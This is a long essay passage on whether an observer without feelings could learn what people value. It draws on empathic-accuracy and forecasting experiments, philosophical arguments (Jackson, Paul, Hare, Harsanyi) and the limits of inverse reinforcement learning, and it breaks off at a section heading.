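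Across all 25 experiments, people who imagined the other person's perspective were slightly less accurate, by 0.23 standard deviations. The effect varied a good deal, and in a few experiments they were more accurate, so this is weak evidence that imagining does much harm. But a large benefit seems unlikely after so many attempts to find one.

Some of the experiments also gave other groups instructions closer to using one's own feelings. Telling people to consult their own feelings made them less accurate at reading faces. Telling them to empathise with the person in each photograph, or to copy the person's expression, made no significant difference. Each result comes from only one or two experiments, so it carries less weight than the main finding.

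In the last experiment, one partner in each of 104 couples predicted, on a seven-point scale, how much the other would agree with 20 statements of opinion. Some first spent five minutes writing about a day in their partner's life as if they were that partner. A group added for this experiment spent the five minutes asking their partner about all or half of the statements.

| Preparation | Correlation with partner's answers | Exact matches out of 20 | Exact matches they expected |
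|---|---|---|---|
| Asked about all 20 statements | 0.81 | 8.6 | 14.8 |
| Asked about half of them | 0.65–0.66 | 6.4–7.4 | 13.5–14.5 |
| Used any strategy they liked | 0.50 | 4.9 | 12.6 |
| Imagined being their partner | 0.39 | 4.0 | 13.5 |

These couples had been together for ten years on average. People who imagined being their partner expected to match more than 13 answers, but they matched about four exactly. Random guessing on a seven-point scale would match about three.

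Asking works because the partner more or less gives away the answers. Asking about half the statements improved accuracy only on that half, so five minutes of questions didn't produce any general insight into the partner, though the researchers had deliberately chosen statements that were unrelated to one another. Surprisingly, people hardly noticed how much asking helped, and those who had asked about everything were only slightly more confident than the rest. Epley and Eyal conclude in *Through a looking glass darkly* that asking is the most widely effective way to become more accurate, and that people can seldom tell when they are using a method that works.

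These experiments do not show that people can understand one another without simulation. Participants who received no instructions could still put themselves in the other person's place, and many probably did so without thinking about it. The experiments therefore compared ordinary judgement with ordinary judgement plus deliberate imagining. They show that the deliberate imagining adds little accuracy, at least when the observer gains no new information.

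Some evidence also suggests that people's own views are a useful guide to what others think. Eyal and colleagues cite a 1987 study by Stephen Hoch in which married people would have predicted their spouses' preferences better by assuming that they agreed about everything. When Eyal's team told people to rely on their own views, their predictions became more self-centred but not significantly less accurate. Couples tend to be alike, so a person who ignores their own opinion loses good evidence about their partner's. However, this evidence is useful only to the extent that the partners are alike, and anyone who knew one partner's opinions could use them to predict the other's.

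Knowing someone for longer doesn't reliably help either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that empathic accuracy tends to fall over a long marriage. Perhaps spouses stop asking what their partner thinks or feels because they assume they already know.

### A stranger's report

People can't say how an experience felt before they have had it. Daniel Gilbert, a psychologist at Harvard, proposed that they should ask someone who has already been through it. National Geographic's *To predict what will make you happy, ask a stranger* describes two experiments that he and his colleagues published in 2009. In the first, 33 female students each went on a five-minute speed date with one of eight men. Before the date, each woman predicted how much she would enjoy it. Some women had a photograph of the man and a profile he had written, while others knew only how much another woman had enjoyed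 her date with him. The gap between predicted and reported enjoyment was half as large for the women who knew the other woman's rating.

In the second experiment, 88 students wrote a story, believing that a reader would use it to sort them into one of three personality types. Half read full descriptions of the types and predicted how each verdict would make them feel. The other half heard only how another student had felt after receiving the least flattering verdict, and predicted their own reaction from that. Everyone then received that same verdict. The prediction errors were 63% smaller among students who had heard about another student's reaction.

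Like the students who misjudged what they would charge for a mug, these people were predicting their own reactions. Even so, their predictions were less accurate than those based on a number from a stranger.

The number may have helped simply because the women tended to expect less enjoyment than they got. Another woman's rating would have corrected that even if it revealed nothing about the man. With so few women, the usual size of the benefit is also uncertain. And a stranger's report is a poor guide where tastes differ widely. Asking another customer how they felt about their phone line would probably not have revealed how attached the widow was to hers.

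Gilbert thinks people exaggerate such differences. In Harvard Gazette's *Do you know what makes you happy?* (2009), he remarks that an alien who knew all of one person's likes and dislikes would know a great deal about the species. If he is right, an observer with no human feelings could learn a lot about what people like from reports alone. Somebody would still have had to go on the date and enjoy it, as the first section claimed about data. Three-quarters of the women in the study still thought the profile and photograph would have served them better.

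### When an observer's own feelings mislead

Imagination can fail because it leaves out a feeling or because the observer has a feeling that the other person lacks. In 2003 the psychologists Leaf Van Boven and George Loewenstein asked people at a gym about a group of hikers lost without food or water. People who had just exercised, and were thirstier themselves, were more likely than people about to start to say that thirst would trouble the hikers more than hunger.

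Bownds (2012), in *We don't project our visceral states*, describes two experiments. In one, people standing outdoors in winter overestimated how much the cold bothered others, and in the other, people who had eaten salty snacks without water overestimated others' thirst. Ahn, Oettingen and Gollwitzer (2017), in *Projection of visceral needs*, found that people projected thirst onto others more when the researchers had made them thirsty and left them that way.

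In the experiments that Bownds describes, people's own cold or thirst stopped influencing their answers when they judged someone with opposing political views. This looks like the quarantine that simulation theorists describe, but people applied it for a bad reason. Conservatives and liberals presumably feel the cold about equally, so a shivering person's discomfort is equally relevant to judging either. People seem to consider whether someone is generally like them, when they should consider whether that person is in the same situation.

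Projection is sometimes accurate. If everyone at a bus stop has been waiting in the snow for an hour, one person's misery is good evidence of how the others feel. It is misleading when someone else has a warmer coat, and the miserable person can't tell that from their own feeling.

### Life on dialysis

Healthy people can underestimate the quality of life of people who are ill. In 1978, Sackett and Torrance found that dialysis patients, who need a machine to clean their blood because their kidneys have failed, rated their quality of life at 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1, while healthy people guessed 0.39.

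That gap doesn't show who was wrong. Patients might exaggerate their happiness to please their carers, or forget the long dull stretches between good moments. Riis, Loewenstein and colleagues (2005), in *Ignorance of Hedonic Adaptation to Hemodialysis*, tried to avoid these problems by measuring mood as it happened. For a week, 49 patients and 49 healthy people of similar age and background carried a handheld computer that beeped at random several times a day. At each beep, they rated how they had felt just before it, from −2 (very unpleasant) to 2 (very pleasant).

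The patients averaged 0.70 and the healthy people 0.83. Chance could easily explain the difference, and the study would probably have detected a difference of 0.23 or more. Patients also predicted and remembered their own moods quite accurately. When healthy people imagined having been on dialysis for as long as these patients, they expected to feel worse than the patients actually did, because they failed to foresee how well people adapt.

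Part of the healthy people's error had nothing to do with dialysis, because they also underestimated how good their own moods were. The patients, in turn, overestimated how happy good health would make them. According to a British Psychological Society summary, they thought they would have been much happier if their kidneys had never failed. They were 49 years old on average and had been on dialysis for about three years, so most had probably spent decades in better health, but that experience did not make their estimates accurate.

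Mood is only part of what people value. A patient who feels fine on most afternoons might still accept a dangerous operation to get off dialysis. Riis and colleagues did not measure patients' willingness to take such a risk. Healthy people could misjudge how patients feel but still know how much they want to be cured. Relatives who must choose for someone too ill to speak have to judge both.

### Having been there

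Feeling what someone else feels sometimes seems to correct a mistake about why they acted as they did. In *Visceral Drives in Retrospect*, the psychologist Loran Nordgren and his colleagues report that rested people underestimated how much fatigue had influenced someone's behaviour, while tired people attributed the behaviour mainly to fatigue. The same difference appeared when people explained their own past actions.

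Everyone has been tired, so the rested people knew the feeling, but they weren't feeling it when they judged, and their memory of it was apparently a weak substitute. This is some of the better evidence that people learn something from a present feeling that they don't get from general knowledge. But it is hard to say how much fatigue contributed to a particular action. The tired people may have been judging its effect accurately, or they may have been projecting their own state, like the people at the gym.

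Nordgren and other colleagues found a similar pattern for rejection in 2011. People the researchers had just excluded from a game thought social pain was worse, both for themselves and for others, than the other participants did. Nearly all of those other participants had presumably been left out at some time in the past, but again, that was not enough to make them judge the pain as severely.

Past experience can even make people harsher. In 2015 Rachel Ruttan, Mary-Hunter McDonnell and Nordgren asked people to judge someone who had failed to cope with an ordeal, such as bullying. People who had come through the same ordeal judged the person more severely than those who had never faced it or were still going through it. The same people who had come through it were kinder than others to someone who had coped. Most people expect someone who has been through an ordeal to be the most forgiving.

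The harshness concerns compassion rather than accuracy. But the explanation for it is that people who had got through the ordeal thought it was easier to overcome, and that judgement could be mistaken. A widower who closed his late wife's phone account years ago, and coped, might for the same reason underestimate how hard it would be for the widow to close her husband's.

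## Is there something about value that only experience can teach?

Everyone in these experiments had feelings of some kind, so the results can't show what a mind without feelings would get wrong. Philosophers have tried to work that out by argument. If feeling gives people knowledge of value that they can't get any other way, an unfeeling observer will lack that knowledge however much data it has.

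### Mary burns her hand

The best-known argument about what only experience can teach is Frank Jackson's, from the 1980s. He imagined Mary, a scientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room and has learned every physical fact about colour vision from a black-and-white television. When she leaves the room and sees a ripe tomato, she seems to learn what it is like to see red. Jackson concluded that not all facts are physical.

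In *Phenomenal Knowledge Why*, Mørch retells the story of Mary with pain in place of colour. This Mary knows everything about the physiology of pain but was born unable to feel it. She finds a cure, tries it on herself, and then badly burns her hand.

Kahane (2009), in *Feeling pain for the very first time*, argues that someone who feels pain for the first time gains knowledge about value. In Mørch's summary, the person learns why pain is bad and why we should not inflict it on others, as well as what it is like. An argument about unfeeling observers can start from there:

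1. Someone who has never felt pain could know every physical fact about it.
2. On first feeling pain, that person would learn that it is bad.
3. So an observer who never feels pain could know every physical fact about it and still not know that it is bad.

In *Metaethical Experientialism*, Lee defends something close to the second premise. Lee holds that anyone who knows what extreme pain is like is in a position to know that it is bad, and invites doubters to press a hand against a hot skillet. Lee doubts that thinking of pain only in terms of what it does, as the state that makes people cry out and pull away, would be enough for someone to work out by reasoning alone that pain is bad.

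But Mary could have asked someone. The real people who have never felt pain gave the dentist's drill about as high a rating as everyone else did, so they had evidently learned that it is something to avoid. Lee allows for this. He says that people who don't know how an experience feels can't learn its value in the way he describes, which leaves open that they could learn it in another way.

It is also unclear that an observer needs the knowledge Mary gains. Kahane argues against theories on which a person's reasons for acting depend on what that person wants. He thinks these theories can't explain what Mary learns, and in a companion paper, *Pain, dislike and experience* (2009), he defends the view that pain is bad because of how it feels, whether or not its badness also requires that people dislike it. If he is right, there is more to the badness of pain than people's wanting to avoid it,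 and an observer could miss that badness while knowing exactly how much each person wants to avoid each pain. But if pain is bad only because people mind it, an observer who knows how much they mind it has missed nothing. On both views, the observer can be right about what people value.

### Understanding why, and knowing that

Mørch's own argument is more of a threat because it concerns what people do. Mørch thinks that when Mary burns her hand, she will tell herself that she now understands why people try to avoid pain. Physical explanations end in laws that nobody can explain, but "because it feels like this" seems to leave nothing further to explain.

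A second character, Maya, has also never felt pain, and unlike Mary she has never learned that people avoid it. According to Mørch, when Maya steps on a nail, she can predict at once, without observing other people, that she and everyone else will try to avoid this feeling unless they have some other reason not to.

Maya has learned from one nail what an unfeeling observer would have to learn from many observations. This is good evidence that feeling makes the inference easier, but it doesn't show that the inference is impossible without feeling, since Mary knew before her accident that people avoid pain. Maya's shortcut can also mislead her. Some people with a condition called pain asymbolia report feeling pain but have no urge to avoid it. Mørch restricts the argument to pain that feels normal, but Maya can't tell from the pain in her own foot which people's pain feels normal.

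The philosopher David Lewis denied that Mary learns any fact. In *What Experience Teaches* (1988), he argued that knowing what an experience is like means being able to remember, imagine and recognise it. In an earlier paper, which Mørch quotes, he also included the ability to predict one's own behaviour. For example, someone who knows the taste of Vegemite, a salty Australian spread, can easily predict whether they would eat a second helping of Vegemite ice cream.

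Schwarz notes that Lewis did not mind if people called the change in Mary "new knowledge", provided that it did not rule out any possibilities. That condition matters for accuracy, because an observer who wonders whether the widow would accept a sound file in place of the phone line needs evidence that favours one answer over the other. If Lewis is right, burning her hand gives Mary no evidence about anyone's pain that she could not have had before, though she may now reach an answer faster.

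Mørch objects that an ability to predict doesn't explain why avoiding pain now makes sense to Mary. That may be true, and Mary may have gained an understanding that no amount of data would have given her. But only knowing what it is like to mind something seems to require a feeling. Someone can know that the widow minds losing the greeting, and how much she would give up to keep it, without knowing what minding it is like.

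### A life nobody can try in advance

L. A. Paul's argument is a direct challenge to this distinction. In *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* (2015), Paul argues that people cannot rationally decide whether to have a child on the basis of what they think it would be like. Her reasoning, which Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, set out in a longer form, is roughly this:

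1. Nobody can know what it is like to have a child of their own before having one.
2. Someone who doesn't know what an experience is like cannot rationally judge how good or bad it would be for them.
3. Someone who cannot judge this cannot rationally choose on that basis.

Paul calls experiences like having a child "epistemically transformative", meaning that a person can learn what they are like only by having them. She compares the childless person to Mary, who can't tell from inside her black-and-white room whether seeing red will delight or terrify her. Paul argues that babysitting is too different from parenthood to show what it is like, and that descriptions can't convey it any more than a lecture can convey the taste of Vegemite.

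If the second premise is true of observers as well as choosers, an observer that has never had any experience can't judge the value of any experience. Dougherty and colleagues accept that people can't know in advance what such an experience is like, but reject the second premise. They point out that two people can have the same experience and value it differently. Mary might prefer the taste of sugar to salt, while her prison guard prefers salt. So an observer that knew exactly how sugar tastes would still have to find out how much each of them values it.

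They describe three ways to estimate the value of an experience without having had it. The first is testimony. A funfair has a "Mystery Closet" that gives visitors some extremely rare experience, and all of the thousands of people who have been in greatly valued it. Mary has no idea what happens in the closet, but she has excellent reason to think she would be glad she went in. The second is to watch how people or animals behave. A dog that races along a beach wagging its tail is plainly enjoying itself, although no human knows what it is like to be that dog. The third is to reason from similar experiences. Someone who hates soy sauce and anchovies will probably hate Vegemite too.

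An unfeeling observer can use people's testimony and behaviour but has no similar experiences of its own. It could partly make up for this by using what it knows about other people's experiences. If most people who dislike anchovies also dislike Vegemite, an observer that has tasted neither can predict that someone who dislikes anchovies will probably dislike Vegemite.

According to Dougherty and colleagues, Paul accepts that testimony works for the Mystery Closet. She is worried instead about experiences that people value very differently. The studies of parents she cites conflict. Many find that parents with children at home are less satisfied with their lives on average, while one found that fathers were more satisfied and mothers were not. We might learn little about a particular person even from good averages.

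Dougherty and colleagues argue that not knowing whether you will like a new experience is ordinary uncertainty. Suppose half of all people quite like durian, a strong-smelling fruit, and the other half find it slightly nauseating. Mary, who has never tasted it, should then think it equally likely that she will like it or not. More evidence about who likes durian would improve her estimate. Tasting it would tell her whether she likes it, but if she wanted to predict a stranger's reaction, her own would be just one more report among many.

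Paul also thinks it would be bizarre for a woman who has always expected children to make her happy to decide against having them because of a survey. This objection concerns how people should choose their own lives, whereas an observer inferring what someone else values has no first-person view to ignore. The observer also usually has an advantage over Paul's would-be parent, because the people it observes have already had the experiences in question and can describe how much those experiences matter to them.

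Two of Paul's qualifications weaken any use of her argument against unfeeling observers. She says that if a perfect duplicate of you had a child, the duplicate could not tell you enough for you to know what it is like, but could tell you what value to put on it, and you could then decide rationally whether to have one. So she accepts that someone could know what an experience is worth without knowing what it is like, if they had a report from someone similar enough. In a footnote, she adds that Jackson's Mary, who knows all of a finished science, might work out which beliefs and desires seeing red would cause in her. Paul sets that possibility aside because no ordinary human has such knowledge. She is arguing about real people with limited evidence, not about what could be known in principle.

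Paul's view also raises a harder problem, which is that having a child can change what a person cares about most. *Transformative Experience*, a review of her book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, reports that she considers the difficulty "doubly serious" for this reason. Suppose a man values his quiet weekends above almost everything, and would stop caring about them within a month of becoming a father. An observer could know both facts and still not know which values to go by in advising him. Feeling what the man feels now, or what he would feel later, would not settle this.

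### Does knowing a wish mean having it?

The moral philosopher R. M. Hare tied knowledge to motivation more closely. In *Moral Thinking* (1981), he imagines a motorist who wants to move someone's bicycle to make room for a car. The cyclist would mildly prefer that it stay where it is. Hare claims that if the motorist fully knows the cyclist's preference, he will acquire an equally strong preference about what should happen if he were in the cyclist's position with the cyclist's wants. He can then weigh that preference against his wish to move the bicycle, as he would weigh any two wishes of his own.

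Hare used the claim to argue for a form of utilitarianism, but it also suggests an argument about observers:

1. To know another person's preference fully is to know what it would be like to be in their place with that preference.
2. Nobody can know this without acquiring an equally strong preference about what should happen to them in that place.
3. So an observer that cannot acquire such preferences cannot fully know what anybody prefers.

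We can test the second premise by looking for the mistakes it predicts. Suppose two motorists both know that the cyclist would be slightly annoyed, would happily accept a small payment, and would be furious about a scratch. They predict everything the cyclist does and says equally well, but only one has come to want the bicycle left alone in the imagined case where he is the cyclist. If Hare's premise is about knowledge in the usual sense, the other motorist should have got something wrong, but it is hard to say what. Hare could insist that this motorist does not *fully* know the cyclist's preference, but then "fully" would just mean "with a matching preference", and the premise would be true by definition.

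According to Rabinowicz (2009), in *Preference Utilitarianism by Way of Preference Change?*, Hare thought the meanings of words made his claim true. He took the word "I" to be partly prescriptive, so that calling an imagined person "I" already expresses concern for that person's wishes. An observer can avoid this by thinking "he would mind" instead of "I would mind if I were him".

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare* questions Hare's idea that "I" is prescriptive. On his view, because Napoleon badly wanted to win at Waterloo, anyone who supposes "I am Napoleon" must, other things being equal, want Napoleon to win in that imagined case. But if my being Napoleon were a genuine possibility like any other, it is puzzling that logic alone could determine my attitude to it. The entry suggests that it would have been more sensible to talk of imagining what it was like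 to be Napoleon. This might leave someone torn about the result of the battle, but only as an effect of imagination on that particular person. Someone else might imagine it just as well and not feel torn.

Rabinowicz describes a counterexample to Hare's principle. A person may know that they would want to cause pain if they were a sadist, yet have no wish now to cause pain in that imagined case. Rabinowicz suggests restricting the principle, perhaps by treating it as a demand of rationality on people whose preferences form an ideally integrated whole. Someone who broke this weaker rule would have less integrated preferences but would not necessarily know less.

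Hare (1964) had asked a similar question about a person's own pain, namely whether someone could give it their full attention and not dislike it in itself. He set aside the footballer who is too busy to notice an injury. Here, too, the answer depends on what counts as "full". If attention is full only when dislike follows, the answer is no by definition, and we learn nothing about pain from it.

Even if Hare's principle were true, it would require the motorist only to have a preference about an imaginary case, not to feel anything, and a system without felt experience might have preferences. Hare also describes something closer to empathic concern than to shared feeling, because the motorist ends up giving the cyclist's wishes some weight.

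### Whose wish is stronger?

To weigh the motorist's wish against the cyclist's, Hare needs to know which is stronger. In a similar case from Rabinowicz, a teacher would prefer to cycle to a meeting, with strength 4, and two waiting students would prefer that the teacher drive, with strengths 3 and 2. The students' preferences add up to 5, so the teacher should drive. If the teacher's preference had a strength of 8, the teacher should cycle, but it is not obvious what anyone could observe that would distinguish 4 from 8. Rabinowicz notes that the existence of a common scale for different people's preferences is highly contentious and that Hare more or less takes it for granted.

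People's choices don't determine a unit or zero point for measuring how much they value things. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism* describes the standard mathematical result, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. If a person's preferences among gambles meet four conditions, we can assign each outcome a number, called its utility, so that the person always prefers the gamble with the highest expected utility. But we can multiply every utility by the same positive number, and add the same constant to each, without changing any of the person's choices.

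Suppose a charity can help either the widow or her neighbour. The widow could lose the greeting, get a sound file of it, or keep the phone line. She is indifferent between getting the file for certain and a gamble with a 60% chance of keeping the line and a 40% chance of losing the greeting. If losing the greeting is 0 and keeping the line is 10, the file is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 to her. The neighbour has a damaged piano. He is indifferent between having it tuned for certain and a gamble with a 50% chance of a full restoration and a 50% chance of no work at all. If no work is 0 and a full restoration is 10, the tuning is worth 5 to him.

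| Outcome | Widow | Neighbour, first scale | Neighbour, second scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst (greeting lost, piano left alone) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Middle (sound file, tuning) | 6 | 5 | 10 |
| Best (phone line, restoration) | 10 | 10 | 20 |

The charity can afford either the file or the tuning. On the neighbour's first scale, the file does more good, by 6 to 5. On the second, the tuning does more good, by 10 to 6. Yet both scales predict the same choices by the neighbour, because half of 20 is 10, just as half of 10 is 5. In general, if we multiply his first scale by a weight *w*, the tuning wins whenever 5*w* is greater than 6, which means whenever *w* is above 1.2. His choices fit every positive value of *w*. (This assumes that we already have each person's own scale. Reading even that from behaviour is difficult.)

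Watching them for longer would not help. If the neighbour would pay more for the tuning than the widow would for the file, he may just be richer. If the widow gave up her file so that he could have his piano tuned, that would be evidence of how much she cares about him, and perhaps of how much she believes the piano matters to him, but it would not show whether she was right about the piano.

Still, people make such comparisons all the time, and some seem plainly right. Losing a child is worse for most people than a stubbed toe is for anyone. This suggests a further argument for feeling:

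1. Choices alone don't fix how strong one person's preferences are compared with another's.
2. People can nevertheless make some of these comparisons correctly.
3. They do it by imagining themselves in each position and noticing which would be worse.
4. So an observer that can't do this can't make the comparisons.

The economist John Harsanyi developed a version of this method. As Adler (2014) describes it in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons*, a spectator considers the lives that various people might lead, imagines being in each person's position, and ranks the lives. Because a single spectator ranks all the lives, the utility scale that represents the ranking covers everyone.

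Goldman (1995), in *Simulation and interpersonal utility*, applied simulation to the same problem. *Simulation theory and interpersonal utility comparisons reconsidered* (2014) separates his claim that ordinary people compare strengths of preference by simulation from his claim that simulation is a reliable way to do it. People could make these comparisons by simulation even if it is unreliable, as it was in a different task for the couples who confidently imagined being their partner.

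### Feeling or similarity?

An observer who simulates two people's experiences compares them on a single scale, which is the observer's own. Suppose the observer imagines losing the greeting, then having an untuned piano, and finds the first worse. To conclude that the widow is worse off than her neighbour, the observer has to assume that each of them reacts about as strongly as the observer would with that person's tastes and history.

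Harsanyi recognised this and called the assumption the similarity postulate. Once we allow for differences in taste, education and so on, we should assume that other people's basic psychological reactions are much like our own. He argued that if two people are alike in every relevant way we can observe, we have no good reason to suppose a hidden difference between them, though he did not think observation could prove the postulate.

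We can test whether the observer's feeling or their similarity to the widow matters by removing one and keeping the other. Suppose the observer has strong feelings but the widow's are only half as intense. The observer imagines her loss, feels dreadful, and overestimates how much she minds, and nothing about the feeling reveals the error.

Now suppose the observer feels nothing but assumes that people are alike in some respects, for example that breaking a wrist is about equally bad for most adults. It learns from the widow's and the neighbour's choices that avoiding a broken wrist is worth 3 on the widow's scale and 5 on the neighbour's first scale. If the injury is equally bad for both, the neighbour's numbers have to be multiplied by 3/5 to put them on the widow's scale. The tuning is then worth 3, compared with 6 for the file, so the charity should help the widow.

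The yardstick may be wrong. The neighbour plays the piano, so a broken wrist could easily be twice as bad for him as for her. In that case *w* is 1.2, and the file and the tuning come out equal. A human observer who imagined both broken wrists would need to know about the piano to make the same correction.

Inferring how bad something would be for other people depends essentially on presuming that people are similar, and an observer without feelings can presume this too. Feeling is convenient because it lets a person with an ordinary human nervous system roughly estimate how bad almost anything would be without studying which losses people mind equally. This saves considerable effort when other people really are similar.

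Human brains are built alike, and people respond in similar ways to similar injuries and losses. Both facts support Harsanyi's postulate, and an observer without feelings can learn them. Someone who thinks feeling is necessary could object that this observer still isn't justified in using the postulate, because humans reach it by extending their own experience of strong feeling to others with similar bodies, and the observer has no such experience. But one person's experience is weaker evidence than these similarities, because it is a single case among billions.

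### What would stay out of reach?

None of these arguments shows that an unfeeling observer could not learn what a particular person values. The widow could reveal by what she does or says what she would hate to lose, which substitutes she would accept and what she would count as a reason, at least if somebody asked her the right questions. But any real observer will have far less evidence than that.

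The observer may never know what her grief is like. It would then lack a fact, if Jackson is right, or an ability, if Lewis is right. This could matter to her, because she might want the company of someone who has lost a husband and knows what it is like. An unfeeling observer could learn that she wants this, and even find her such a person, but it could not offer that company itself.

An unfeeling observer depends completely on beings that feel to learn the value of experiences nobody has yet had, as the claim about data implies. If a new drug produced a feeling unlike any other, a human observer could take it and find out whether the feeling was worth having, but an unfeeling observer would have to wait for somebody's report. Without trying the drug or hearing from someone who had, either observer would be guessing.

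Strength of feeling could also differ without any detectable sign. Suppose the neighbour's feelings are half as intense as they seem, but his brain, words and choices are all the same as they would be at full intensity. Some philosophers would deny that this is possible. If it is possible, an observer who shares his sadness about the piano could detect the difference no better than one who feels nothing, because both observers rely on the same words and the same facial expressions.

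## Can preferences be read off behaviour without a human-like mind?

An unfeeling observer could record everything the widow does for years. Whether that record would be enough to infer what she values is partly a mathematical question, which computer scientists have studied since the late 1990s under the name inverse reinforcement learning.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function, which scores how good each outcome is, and a machine learns by trial and error to earn a high total. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from the behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. Engineers like this approach because good driving, for example, is much easier to record than to define.

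### Three Sundays in four

The simplest methods assume that people always do what is best for them. But suppose the widow rings the greeting on three Sundays in four and leaves the phone alone on the other, for no reason anyone can see. Unless she is indifferent, she sometimes picks the worse option. Most researchers allow for this with a noisy-choice model, also called Boltzmann rationality. In this model, the chance that she picks A over B is

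P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−b × d))

Here *d* is the reward of A minus the reward of B, and *b* is her degree of rationality. If *b* is 0, she is equally likely to pick either option. If *b* is large, she nearly always picks the better one, and if it is negative, she tends to pick the worse one.

Let A be ringing the greeting. She does this 75% of the time, so e^(−b × d) must equal 1/3, which makes *b* × *d* about 1.1. Her choices reveal nothing else, and many pairs of numbers have that product:

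| Rationality (*b*) | Reward difference (*d*) | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | She gets a little more from ringing, and chooses fairly sensibly |
| 0.1 | 11 | She gets far more from ringing, but chooses almost at random |
| −1 | −1.1 | Ringing is bad for her, and she tends to do what is bad for her |

Watching her for 400 Sundays would fix the product more exactly but would never separate the two numbers.

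Confusing 1.1 with 11 often does little harm, because the unit for measuring one person's rewards is arbitrary. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that an observer who assumes the wrong positive value of *b* will still rank a person's possible courses of action correctly. No other error in the noisy-choice model is harmless in this sense. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the same result at greater length.

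One such error is to assume that *b* never changes. Suppose the widow picks the cheaper of two phone tariffs nine times in ten, which makes *b* × *d* about 2.2. If she is equally rational in both choices, the saving matters twice as much to her as the call. But if she is upset on Sundays and her *b* falls to a quarter of its value when she compares tariffs, the call matters twice as much as the saving. A human observer might suspect this drop from having made erratic choices while upset, whereas an observer without feelings would need to have learned that grief makes people erratic.

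Other assumptions can fail too. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) points out that we can't fully determine what a person believes about the world from their behaviour, so we can't be sure what they would do if the world changed. The widow might ring because she loves the greeting, or because she thinks the company deletes mailboxes that nobody calls. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) adds that earlier methods that allow for imperfect choices assume people always choose in the same way, although people are often still learning what they like.

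### Any values can explain any behaviour

The most troubling possibility is that ringing is bad for the widow. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that the problem is general. It describes a person as a reward function and a planner, which is the rule, rational or not, that turns the reward function into behaviour. The number *b* describes a very simple planner. The paper assumes that the observer already knows what the person would do in every possible situation, so the observer would learn nothing from further watching. It only has to divide the widow's behaviour into what she wants and how she goes about getting it.

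Their first result is that an observer cannot infer preferences from behaviour without making assumptions. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner will turn that reward function into that behaviour, because a planner can ignore the reward function and produce the behaviour regardless. Everything the widow does is compatible with her loving the greeting, hating it, or caring only about something unrelated, such as the price of zinc. Mathematicians call results like this "no free lunch" theorems. An assistant acting on her behalf can't guarantee a good outcome by being cautious, either. Whatever it does, there is some reward function for which its shortfall from the best possible outcome is at least half the largest shortfall any assistant could have for any reward function.

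A planner that ignores its reward function seems contrived, and scientists usually dismiss contrived explanations by preferring simple ones, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann's second result is that this doesn't work here. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Every explanation of the widow's behaviour has to reproduce that behaviour, so none can be much shorter than the shortest program that does only that. Three absurd explanations add hardly anything to that program:

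| Planner | Reward function | What it implies about the widow |
|---|---|---|
| Does what she does, whatever the reward | Zero for everything | She values nothing |
| Picks the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what she does |
| Picks the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She always does the worst thing she could |

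There is also a more disturbing explanation. We can take whatever account of her seems right, reverse every number in the reward function, and reverse the planner so that it favours low reward instead of high. The two reversals cancel out, so the predicted behaviour is the same. The program is about as long as before, but it now describes a woman who dreads the greeting and acts against her own preferences as effectively as we thought she acted on them.

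All these explanations predict the same behaviour, including what she would do if the company offered her a sound file. But they imply different ways to help her, and an assistant that believed the reversed explanation might cancel the line to be kind. If she cried at losing the greeting, that would not correct the assistant, because this framework treats crying as more behaviour to explain. Anyone who takes tears as a sign of loss already assumes something about how feelings lead to behaviour.

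People occasionally face this kind of ambiguity. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a very good hand that Bob could beat only with an unlikely pair of cards, but he has been betting confidently. She calls. She may want his money and have worked out the odds, or she may be attracted to him, think from his manner that he has the better hand, and want him to enjoy winning. In that hand, the two explanations give her exactly opposite reward functions. Seeing how Alice reached her decision might show which is right, but only to an observer who could tell which parts of her brain represented the cards and which represented Bob.

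Armstrong and Mindermann's argument that simplicity favours the absurd explanations also requires the sensible explanation to be more complicated than they are, which the two offer as a conjecture. A sensible explanation has to distinguish people's mistakes from what they want, which takes a lot of detail. For example, in one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann also note that people from different cultures explain the same behaviour differently, and that changing the order of questions can change what someone says about their own values.

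### Is the problem real?

Critics have replied that the argument would also rule out physics. We could explain everything that has ever happened by starting with an empty universe and adding a "law" that lists every event in order. Physicists reject this explanation because they trust that favouring simplicity leads to better laws. The critics add that a sensible account of a person could be very complicated and still be the shortest one that reproduces what that person does.

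Armstrong answers that physicists mainly want to predict events, and simplicity is fine for that. Dividing behaviour into wants and mistakes is a further step, which still has to be taken even when prediction is perfect. The critics reply that physicists also have to separate laws from starting conditions to work out what would have happened if things had begun differently. I think the critics are right that the conjecture remains unproved. But their reply doesn't address the reversed explanation, which predicts equally well what the widow would have done in other circumstances.

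*Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* (Armstrong, 2019) discusses a subtler doubt, raised by a commenter called Veedrac. Even if we can't use simplicity to choose between two mathematical descriptions, we might still use it to distinguish a real person who competently seeks good outcomes from one who seeks bad outcomes but is reliably incompetent. Armstrong replies that there is no such difference between them. In his view, "she wants to hear his voice" is an interpretation we put on the widow for some purpose, and no fact about her makes it the only correct one.

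That is a strong philosophical claim, and the mathematics doesn't establish it. The theorem shows that behaviour doesn't determine what people want. It might still be true that the widow wants to hear the greeting, just as Alice's poker game might have a true explanation that nobody at the table could discover.

*The Specification Trap* (2025) objects to the framework itself, arguing that methods of this kind allow for uncertainty about which utility function a person has, but not about whether people have one at all. If no division into planner and reward function fits people well, it is not surprising that no single division is best. But anyone helping the widow still has to decide whether an unpaid bill reflects a change of heart or an oversight.

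### Why people agree about one another

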